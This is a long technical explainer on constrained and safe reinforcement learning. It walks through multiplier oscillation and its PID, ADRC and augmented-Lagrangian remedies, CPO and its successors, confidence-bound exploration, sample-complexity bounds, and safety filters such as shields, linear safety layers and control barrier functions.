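When the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier gives the right return, but an agent trained with that multiplier may still not find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this approach can fail badly.

Their agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From R0 it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. (These are minimum requirements rather than cost limits, but the mathematics is the same.) Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step, so it spends exactly a third of its time in each state.

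The Lagrangian replaces the constraints with weights, so each step earns 1 point in R0, λ1 in R1 and λ2 in R2. If both weights are below 1, the agent should return to R0 whenever it can. It then spends half its time there, which leaves too little time to meet the constraints on R1 and R2. If either weight is above 1, the agent should stay in the region with the larger weight. If both are 1, every step earns one point, so all policies tie. The optimal multipliers are therefore λ1 = λ2 = 1, but they don't determine which policy the agent should follow.

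The proposed remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent sees many combinations of states and multipliers, drawn at random, and learns the best action for each weighting. The multipliers change only after training, when the agent is at work. Every T_0 steps, it compares the time it has spent in each region with the requirement and updates:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(c_i − share of the last T_0 steps spent in region i)),

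where c_i is the required share. A neglected region gains weight until the agent switches to it. The multiplier works as a memory of the shortfall, much as the remaining budget does in Sauté RL, except that it enforces a long-run average rather than a hard limit on each episode.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting trajectory meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. They also prove that its average return is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B bounds how far a step's reward can be from its requirement. The proof assumes that each batch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average, though a variant relaxes this assumption. In a larger version, the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

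The method never finds the randomized policy. In the three-state task, the agent switched between always leaving R1 and always staying there, and only the average over time came to a third. This is fine for a patrol robot, but a car using the same method would alternate between periods of reckless and timid driving.

An ordinary primal-dual method, which adjusts one policy and its multipliers together, switches in the same way but more slowly, because it must relearn the policy each time. In the three-state task, λ1 passed 1 after about 382,000 batches of ten steps, but the policy did not switch until about batch 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger.

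### Damping the oscillation

This delay between price and policy also explains why ordinary training runs oscillate. Go back to the one-state example, and suppose that the policy now changes gradually. Let p change at the rate a(6 − λ) and λ at the rate b(p − 0.2), with a and b positive. Combining the two gives

p″ = −ab(p − 0.2),

where each prime denotes a rate of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. As long as p stays between 0 and 1, it swings around 0.2 for ever. The multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind, because it continues to rise until the cost has come back down to the limit.

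Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues had released a year earlier. Costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments they tried. The standard update adds up past violations, which is integral control, and badly tuned integral controllers oscillate in this way. Achiam (2021) recounts in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Safety Gym had exposed the limits of CPO, an earlier trust-region method, and prompted the change of direction that led to this idea.

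They replaced the integral controller with a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. After each batch:

Δ = J_c − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_c − J_c,prev)).

J_c,prev is the cost of the previous batch, and the three K's are gains that the designer chooses. The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises the multiplier as soon as the limit is exceeded and lowers it as soon as the violation ends. In the one-state example, it adds the damping term −aK_P p′ to the equation above, so the oscillations die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier when cost is increasing, even if cost is still below the limit. The integral term is still needed because, with only a proportional term and K_P = 10, the multiplier reaches 6 only when p is 0.8, so the agent would settle at four times the limit.

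In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, proportional control removed most of the oscillation at each of four cost limits while keeping returns high. Across four environments, it reduced the total violation over training for a wide range of K_I values. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extreme values and lowered the return. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot.

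The gains also depend on the reward's units, because multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ 10 times larger. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training was then nearly identical when rewards were 10 times larger or smaller.

Later researchers have had less success with PID control. Sootla and colleagues found no significant difference between it and a standard multiplier, even after much tuning. When a simulated car had to reach goals, PID control lowered the average cost during training from 16.7 to 13.7 but raised the 99th percentile from 64 to 83. A 2025 comparison by Spoor and colleagues reportedly found that PID control often does no better than the plain update. The benefit of PID control probably depends on how badly the plain multiplier was tuned, which varies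 between studies.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control. It makes two changes. The first replaces the fixed limit with a moving target, r(t), which starts at the untrained policy's cost and falls smoothly to d. The second treats everything unknown about training as a single disturbance, f. In the simplest model, the cost obeys J_c″ = f − λ. A component called an observer estimates f from the recent course of the cost, and the controller offsets it. With e = J_c − r(t), the multiplier becomes

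λ = (k_p + ωk_d)e + (k_d + ω)e′ + ωk_p ∫e dt − r″,

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω sets how quickly the observer adapts. The first three terms are a PID controller applied to e, and if r(t) is fixed at d the formula reduces to PID. So the new elements are the moving target and a rule for choosing ω from the data.

These tables give the share of training during which two simulated vehicles exceeded the limit:

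| Base algorithm and task | Standard multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

TRPO is a trust-region method, and TD3 reuses old data. The gains are substantial with PPO and TRPO but small with TD3 on RacecarGoal. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, and removing the adaptive ω raised it to 54%, so both parts help reduce violations.

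Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present the rule for ω as a replacement for tuning by trial and error, but the other gains still matter a lot. Changing k_p from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, which is still below PID's 79%. On a swimming task, fully trained policies exceeded the limit 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% under PID.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives the constraint the same weight throughout the environment. If the constraint must hold in every state, that weight is likely to be too high on an empty road and too low beside a cliff. Some methods therefore train a second network that outputs a separate multiplier, λ(s), for each state.

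Networks that output a multiplier for each state oscillate even more. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Raising the multiplier at the edge of an obstacle also raises it in nearby safe states, because networks generalise. And once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, the network gets little training data from there and can stop assigning it a high multiplier.

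Let F(s) be the expected discounted number of unsafe steps after state s, so that F(s) = 0 means the policy stays safe from there. The new method maximises

J(π) − (1/2κ) E_s[ max(0, λ(s) + κF(s))² − λ(s)² ],

where κ is a positive penalty weight. For small violations this resembles the ordinary Lagrangian plus a penalty that grows with the square of the violation.

The one-state example shows why the squared term helps. With F = p − 0.2, κ = 10 and λ = 0, the objective is highest at p = 0.8. The update λ ← max(0, λ + κ(p − 0.2)) then gives λ = 6, and with that multiplier the objective has a single maximum at p = 0.2, which removes both the indifference and the cycle. The effective multiplier at any moment is λ + κ(p − 0.2), so it responds immediately to a violation, as proportional control does. Stooke and colleagues had noted this similarity.

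The second change is in how the multiplier network learns. A gradient step on its weights can change λ(s) by quite different amounts in different states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead compute a target for each sampled state, max(0, λ(s) + κF(s)), and train the network to match it. They do this once every 200 policy updates and gradually increase κ, up to 5, while violations remain large.

On eight simulated tasks, with five runs each, the method had the best overall balance of return and cost among the algorithms compared. Replacing the targets with ordinary gradient steps brought back some of the oscillation. The learned multipliers also made physical sense. They rose around each obstacle as the robot's speed increased, since a faster robot needs more room to brake.

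They also prove that the multipliers converge and that the policies approach an optimum. The proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and that F is convex in it for every state. Neural network policies don't generally satisfy these strong assumptions. The zero-gap theorem avoids them by switching to occupancy measures, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues say that this is hard with infinitely many constraints. The experiments relaxed the constraint from F(s) ≤ 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, a state satisfies the relaxed constraint even if one unsafe step is certain to follow 230 steps later.

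### Making the last policy converge

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to the average of all the policies produced in training, but designers normally deploy the last one. The average is hard to deploy because averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their behaviour, and storing thousands of networks to pick one at random is impractical.

Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the policy and multiplier themselves converge. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) is part of the theoretical work on how to obtain it. An earlier method, ReLOAD (2023), uses "optimistic" updates, which replace the current gradient g_k with 2g_k − g_{k−1}, a simple forecast of the next gradient.

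Near the solution of the one-state example, if p and λ change at the same time with a step size of 0.1, ordinary gradient updates move them about 0.5% further from the solution at each step. Optimistic updates bring them about 0.5% closer. Changing p and λ in turn, as PPO-Lagrangian does, keeps them circling the solution at a roughly constant distance.

Another approach adds a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the policy. The best value of p then changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 1 to 0. If the bonus is the entropy itself, the agent chooses p = 0.2 when λ is about 7.4, and small enough updates settle there. The bonus also solves the monitoring problem. At λ1 = λ2 = 1 all policies earn the same reward, so the agent chooses the most random one, the fair coin. The fair coin happens to be the right policy in this example, but the bonus usually makes the agent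 somewhat more random than it should be and lowers its return. The designer therefore has to keep the bonus small, but the smaller it is, the more abruptly the policy switches as λ changes.

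## Limiting violations while the agent is still learning

Multiplier methods can go through many unsafe policies before they reach a safe one. An agent that learns on a real road can avoid this only if it starts with some knowledge of what is dangerous.

A safe starting policy gives the agent something to fall back on before it has learned much. For driving, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a cautious rule-based controller with strict speed limits. A rough model of the environment, with bounds on its errors, lets the agent rule out plans that might be unsafe. If the environment is smooth, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results, the agent can draw conclusions about states it hasn't visited. Many methods need more than one of these.

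### Constrained Policy Optimization

The best-known method that relies on a safe starting policy is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. CPO changes the policy in small steps, each chosen so that the next policy should also meet the limit.

To do this, it has to predict the cost of a policy that the agent hasn't run yet. There is an exact formula for the change in cost from an old policy π to a new one π′:

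J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where A_c(s, a), as in PPO-Lagrangian, is action a's extra cost compared with π's average. The average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The agent has data only from the states that π visits, so CPO uses those instead. This gives an estimate, or surrogate, which is accurate if the two policies behave similarly and therefore visit similar states.

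CPO keeps them similar with a trust region, which limits the average KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies to δ. Each update solves the problem:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence from π_k ≤ δ.

In the earlier one-state example, the agent should choose the fast action 20% of the time. If it starts at 10% and the trust region allows a change of five percentage points per update, CPO moves to 15%, then to 20%, and stays there. CPO also uses Lagrange multipliers, but it calculates them from scratch at every update, so they can't lag behind the policy and cause oscillations.

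The surrogate is exact in that example because there is only one state. A car, however, can steer into states where the old policy never went. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting violation:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_c is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 ε_c. If ε_c is 0.1 and the limit is 25, the bound is 165. That excludes nothing if each step costs at most 1, because no policy can then have a discounted cost above 100. For the bound to be within one unit of the limit, δ would have to be about 0.0000005. The bound is useful mainly for explaining why small steps are safer, and real violations are usually much smaller than it allows.

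### What the practical algorithm gives up

Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update, which adds a penalty for divergence to the cost constraint. If the starting policy is safe, this update never produces a policy that exceeds the cost limit. They replaced the penalty with a trust region because the stricter update's steps would probably have been too small to be useful.

Solving the trust-region problem exactly is also impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore approximates the return and cost as linear near the current policy and the KL divergence as quadratic, and estimates all three from a finite batch of episodes. It then shortens the step until the surrogate constraint holds on that batch. This catches errors from the linear approximation, but not errors from the surrogate or from an unrepresentative batch.

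A bad step can leave the policy so far over the limit that the approximate problem has no solution. CPO then ignores reward and takes a recovery step:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − √(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

where θ_k holds the network's parameters, b is the gradient of the cost and H is the curvature of the KL divergence. The step goes in the direction that lowers cost fastest and stops at the edge of the trust region. *CSPO* (2026), a later method, describes CPO's update as one that "enforces feasibility at each iteration", which is more than the original paper proved.

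To provide a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned model's estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. They tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. A multiplier method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but was less reliable during training. With a four-legged robot, for example, it roughly met the constraint until the robot learned to run at around iteration 350, after which the multiplier adjusted too slowly. Most of these comparisons used the cost that included the margin. CPO nearly met the limit on the true cost even without the margin, though it did less well on the later Safety Gym benchmark.

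### Projection and first-order successors

Later methods mostly keep the small steps but calculate them differently. PCPO (projection-based CPO) first takes a step that improves the return, ignoring cost, and then projects the result onto the nearest policy that meets an approximate version of the limit. FOCOPS (first-order constrained optimisation in policy space) calculates the ideal next policy without considering the network, then trains the network to match it. It needs only ordinary gradients, so it avoids the computationally intensive calculations with H. CUP (constrained update projection) has an improvement step and a projection step, like PCPO, but uses ordinary gradients for both, like FOCOPS.

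CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation) is simpler and has no multiplier to tune. If the estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than a set tolerance, the next update reduces cost. Otherwise, it increases reward. The algorithm therefore responds only after a violation. With all four methods, an error in the estimated cost can still produce an unsafe policy during training.

When the direction that raises return conflicts with the direction that lowers risk, Hao and colleagues' method removes from each the part that opposes the other. They prove that with exact gradients and a small enough step, this update both raises return and lowers risk. In an emergency-braking test, the trained policy was feasible from every state they evaluated, with an average gap of 1.05% from the optimum. However, lowering risk at every step doesn't make a dangerous starting policy safe.

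Another approach changes the shape of the trust region. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses a measure of distance between policies that acts as a barrier at the cost limit, so the trust region contains only safe policies. In theory, this guarantees safety throughout training, but the paper describes its contribution as reducing violations, because an algorithm that estimates costs from samples can misjudge where the limit is.

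### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

CPO treats a cost estimate from ten episodes the same as one from ten thousand. Confidence-bound methods give each estimate a range that narrows as data accumulate. The agent is optimistic about return and pessimistic about cost, so it judges each policy by the highest plausible value of both. This encourages it to try unfamiliar policies but stops it from trying those that could be unsafe.

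Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent has these estimates:

| Policy | Return | Cost | Highest plausible return | Highest plausible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 ± 2 | 5 (known) | 42 | 5 |
| Brisk | 60 ± 10 | 15 ± 8 | 70 | 23 |
| Fast | 80 ± 15 | 22 ± 13 | 95 | 35 |

The fast policy probably meets the limit, but its cost could be as high as 35, so the agent rules it out. It runs the brisk policy instead, because that has the higher plausible return of the remaining two. The agent also learns about the fast policy from the new data, to the extent that the two policies visit the same states. If the uncertainty about the fast policy's cost falls from 13 to 3 and the estimate stays at 22, the agent can try that policy next. Uncertainty typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so this reduction would take about 19 times as much relevant data.

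If the true costs all lie within their ranges, every policy the agent runs meets the limit. The designer chooses how likely this must be, such as 99%, and a higher probability means wider ranges and slower progress.

At the start of training, the ranges can be so wide that no policy meets a pessimistic cost constraint. *DOPE* (2021) therefore first runs a known safe policy for a set number of episodes. It then chooses policies using an optimistic objective, an optimistic transition model and a pessimistic cost constraint. The optimistic transition model helps because the pessimistic constraint discourages the agent from visiting unfamiliar states, the ones it most needs to learn about.

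Li and colleagues' method can use the fast policy sooner. Before each episode it chooses at random between the candidate and the known safe policy, choosing the safe one with probability

ψ = (highest plausible cost − d) / (highest plausible cost − cost of the safe policy).

For the fast policy this is (35 − 25)/(35 − 5), or one third. Even if the fast policy's cost really is 35, the expected cost of the mixture is 5/3 + 70/3 = 25. Li and colleagues count this as zero violation because the random choice is part of the policy. But the agent would then follow a policy with an expected cost of 35 in two episodes out of three. Like any limit on average cost, this protects poorly against a crash.

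The setting has several rewards, such as efficiency and low energy use, whose relative importance is a matter of preference. One version of the algorithm learns a policy for a given preference. Another explores safely once and can then calculate a safe policy for any preference without collecting more data. Both versions require the designer to know a policy that stays strictly within the limit and to know that policy's costs. Both apply to problems with finite numbers of states and actions.

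### Learning about states the agent has not visited

A robot's states are usually continuous, so it rarely visits the same one twice and has to generalise from nearby ones. Many methods do this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar at every point. The error bar is narrow near the data and widens with distance, at a rate that depends on how smooth the designer assumes the function being modelled to be. After a car has taken a bend at 50 and 55 km/h, the error bar could be fairly narrow at 57 km/h but would be very wide at 90 km/h.

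In their work on the equilibrium between feasible zone and uncertain model, Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Their feasible zone is like a feasible region, but it consists of state-action pairs and must be safe even under the worst outcomes the agent's model allows. The agent can collect data only inside the zone, so the zone can grow only if those data narrow the model's predictions outside it, which requires some continuity in the environment.

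The algorithm assumes that the distance between two outcomes is at most L times the distance between the state-action pairs that led to them. Suppose L is 2 and the agent has observed that one state-action pair leads to position 10. Any pair within 0.5 of that one must then lead to a position between 9 and 11, so the agent can discard any other prediction. The algorithm finds the largest feasible zone under the current model, collects data throughout it and discards the predictions that the data contradict. It repeats these steps until it reaches the equilibrium, where neither the zone nor the model changes.

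There were no violations in three simulated tasks, but the algorithm didn't always find the whole of the true feasible zone:

| Task | Rounds to equilibrium | Share of true feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Controlling a pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Steering a unicycle around an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

Results depended heavily on L. On the first task, where the true value of L is 1.73, the algorithm found the whole zone with L set to 1.90 but only 1% of it with L set to 2.00. Setting L too low is worse, because the agent may discard outcomes that can happen, and the safety guarantee then fails. Initial knowledge mattered just as much. In the table's result for this task, the agent started with an exact model of a small area around the centre, and without that model it found only 0.04% of the zone. The tasks used small grids because computing time grows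 with the cube of the number of state-action pairs.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous states by drawing many possible versions of the dynamics from a Gaussian process. A policy must keep its expected cost below a slightly tightened limit in every version. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true dynamics, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. The agent must also choose policies that take it through sufficiently uncertain states, and exploration ends when no safe policy does so.

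With high probability, the method provably keeps every policy the agent runs within the limit and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. That policy is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach from its starting policies by gradual changes that stay safe throughout. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a smooth prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that is safe by a margin under every initially plausible version of the dynamics.

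The number of samples it requires can be enormous:

M ≥ ln(p) / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where p is the permitted probability that no sample is close enough, n is the number of state variables, B bounds the error of the prior model, and φ grows as the designer demands a closer match. With p = 0.05, B = 2 and φ = 1, two state variables need about 1,200 samples and ten need about 32 trillion. Vignola and colleagues write that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover a run with fewer.

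In simulation, their method learned to swing up a pendulum, and a pole on a cart, without exceeding the limit in any of five runs per task. A version that checked safety only under the average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres, using an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and starting from recorded drives. In three runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the cost limit. The average-prediction version had higher costs during training. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't apply to neural ensembles, and three runs are too few to establish a low failure rate.

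A learned model can also help the agent choose individual actions. At every step, *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses a neural world model to simulate many possible futures, predicts the reward and cost of each, and carries out the best plan among those it predicts to be safe. It combines this planning with a Lagrange multiplier. The plans are only as safe as the model's predictions, and the model has to learn about danger from collected data. Vignola and colleagues accordingly place SafeDreamer, along with CPO, among methods that ensure safety only once training has converged.

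### The price of zero violation

Theorists have worked out how many more samples a learner needs if it may not exceed the limit at all. The answer depends mainly on the slack, ζ, which is the difference between the cost limit and the cost of the safest policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner with a simulator that it can query for any state and action. To come within ε of the best return, it needs roughly this many samples, leaving out constants and logarithms:

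- SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) if the final policy may exceed the limit by ε
- SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the limit.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The smaller figure is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Requiring zero violation multiplies it by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²), and Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case.

Roughly speaking, the factor arises because the learner can't measure cost exactly, so it has to aim below the limit by a margin as large as its error. Each unit of margin reduces the return by the value of the Lagrange multiplier, which can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ) when rewards are at most 1 per step. To lose no more than ε of return, the learner must therefore estimate costs to within (1 − γ)ζε instead of ε. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which gives the extra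 factor.

If the cost per step is at most 1, the factor depends only on the slack as a share of the largest possible total cost. A slack of 50% multiplies the samples needed by about 4, a slack of 10% by about 100, and a slack of 1% by about 10,000. Suppose the largest possible total cost is 100, the limit is 25, and the safest policy has a total cost of 15. The slack is then 10%. Raising the limit to 35 would double the slack and reduce the samples needed to a quarter.

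A designer can avoid many of these extra samples by accepting a lower return. Training with a limit of 24 and a tolerance of 1 produces a policy that meets a limit of 25 with fewer samples. Its return will be close to the best possible under a limit of 24, which may be well below the best under 25 when the slack is small.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves similar rates without a simulator, for an agent that learns by running whole episodes. With H steps per episode, the agent needs about SAH³/ε² episodes if small violations are acceptable and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if they are not. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows the same 1/ζ² dependence for tasks that continue indefinitely without discounting.

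In all three results, "zero violation" refers only to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers every policy that the agent runs, but it depends more steeply on the slack, which here means the slack of the known safe policy. After T episodes, the main term in their bound on the loss of return is proportional to 1/(slack²√T), so if the slack halves, the agent needs 16 times as many episodes to keep the same bound. Because this is an upper bound, the number of episodes actually needed may be lower.

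If the designer has a safe policy but doesn't know its cost, the agent can run that policy repeatedly until it has a good enough estimate. With 100 steps per episode, a slack of 20, a million planned episodes and a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a maximum of about 4,000 episodes for this.

With no known safe policy, the agent has to risk violations while it looks for one. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that the number of episodes this search takes grows at most with 1/slack⁴, and Li and colleagues reduce this to 1/slack², ignoring logarithmic factors. Total violation stops growing once the search ends, but it can be large by then. For a problem with ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a slack of 2, the main expression in Li and colleagues' bound is about half a million episodes.

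## Correcting unsafe actions before they are carried out

A policy that meets its cost limit can still propose a dangerous action. A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out, both during training and afterwards. The loop is much the same in every version:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the consequences.
3. If they are acceptable, the machine carries out the action unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes a safer one.

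The rule that makes a robot helicopter climb near the ground is a simple filter, but most machines need better predictions. For example, the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but a filter that predicts only one 0.1-second step ahead will allow full speed until the car is 2 metres from the wall. A useful filter has to keep the car inside the feasible region, and filters differ mainly in how they determine that region.

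### Shields built from a rule and a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a filter, called a shield, from a safety rule in temporal logic and a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. The model must allow for everything that can happen in the real environment, but it doesn't need to include probabilities.

In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank with little energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

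Software combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. On each turn the environment can do anything the model allows, and the controller then sets the valve. Solving the game means finding every state from which the controller can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. It stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level gets low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

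A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace unsafe choices. Replacement works even when the policy can't be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule if the model of the environment is right. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only when, in some environment consistent with the model, the rule could then be broken no matter what the agent did next.

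In a simulated driving task, software computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. A shield can also be much simpler than the policy it protects. In the submarine game Seaquest, a neural network learned from screen images, but the shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had collected. Shields are also convenient when requirements change. *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out that if designers build a rule into training, they must produce a new policy whenever the rule changes.

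The shield's safety guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the valve lets in 3 litres a second, more than the model allows, a shield that permits opening it at 93 litres can let the level reach 102. The shield's construction also counts any behaviour that the model excludes as a win for the controller, so after such behaviour the shield may permit every action.

### A linear safety layer

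For continuous actions such as speed or thrust, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replace the hand-written model with a learned prediction one step ahead:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c is a measured quantity that must stay at or below a limit C, such as a temperature. A small neural network outputs g(s), which says how much each part of the action changes c. The filter, or safety layer, then picks the action closest to the proposal that keeps the predicted value within the limit. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the answer is a short formula:

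a* = a − λg(s), where λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s))).

Suppose a data centre is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and each action sets a computing load and a fan speed. If g(s) is (2, −1), a unit of load adds two degrees and a unit of fan speed removes one. The policy proposes a load of 1 with the fan off, which would raise the temperature to 26°C. Then λ is 1/5, and the corrected action is a load of 0.6 with a fan speed of 0.2, which brings the temperature to exactly 25°C.

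Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Agents with the layer had no violations in any of the ten runs per task, whereas agents penalized for approaching the walls had many. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target. Repeating one random action throughout each training episode gave a more accurate model but a worse safety layer, so a low prediction error is not good evidence that a filter will work.

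The layer predicts only one step ahead, and it handled the spaceship's inertia because the researchers moved the limits inwards. In a corridor of width 1, it started correcting at 0.05 from each wall. That is reasonable for slow systems, but the car at 20 m/s would need a margin of 40 metres. The formula also assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time, and it ignores the machine's physical limits, so it can produce a fan speed the fan can't reach. The random episodes ended when the agent crossed a boundary, so collecting the data causes violations unless the operator sets that boundary well inside the real limit.

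### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures the remaining safety margin and is zero or more in every safe state. The filter limits how fast the margin can shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.5 metres away, so its margin h is 1.5 metres. The rule lets it use up to 20% of its current margin in each 0.1-second step. If the policy proposes a closing speed of 5 m/s, the robot would move 0.5 metres in one step. The rule allows only 0.3 metres, so the filter cuts the speed to 3 m/s. At the next step, the margin is 1.2 metres and the top speed is 2.4 m/s. If the robot keeps moving at the top allowed speed, the margin falls to about 0.16 metres after one second and keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

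Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition. If the state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f is the machine's own drift and B(x)u is the effect of action u, every action must satisfy

∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the margin's rate of change, and α sets how fast the margin may shrink. For the robot, α(h) = 2h per second gives the same 3 m/s. The filter chooses the action that satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposal.

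Finding a valid h is the hard part. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If its brakes slow it by only 2 m/s every second, it needs 2.25 metres to stop from 3 m/s. At 2 metres from the wall, it will therefore hit the wall at 1 m/s, even though the filter allowed that initial speed. A valid barrier has to include the stopping distance, as in h = x − 0.5 − v²/(2a), which is the car's feasibility formula with the sign reversed and the half-metre gap subtracted. This caps the speed at about 2.4 m/s when the robot is 2 metres away.

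A complicated machine usually has no such formula. Engineers can compute the feasible region numerically on a grid, but a grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten.

### Guarantees for a ten-variable drone

Yun and colleagues avoid the grid by using a backup policy. At each step, their filter simulates what would happen if the backup took over. The current state is safe if the machine would stay safe and reach a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The filter permits only actions that leave the backup able to do this. The backup policy need not be proven good, because a poor one makes the filter more cautious but not unsafe.

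The backup policy is trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward is βᴺ if it reaches the small region safely in N steps, with β just below 1, and zero if it fails, so it learns to get there quickly. The task policy is then trained with the filter attached.

In their hardest test, a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, tried to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 metres, under a ceiling of 3 metres. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes per trained policy:

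| Method | Episodes with no violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Same filter, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding, another backup method | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Fixed high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

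All four filters kept the drone below the ceiling, but the largest error was six times the smallest. The barrier filter did badly partly because its condition could adjust the drone's thrust but not its rotation. The comparison is a little unfair to CPO and the multiplier method, which limit expected cost rather than aim for zero violations.

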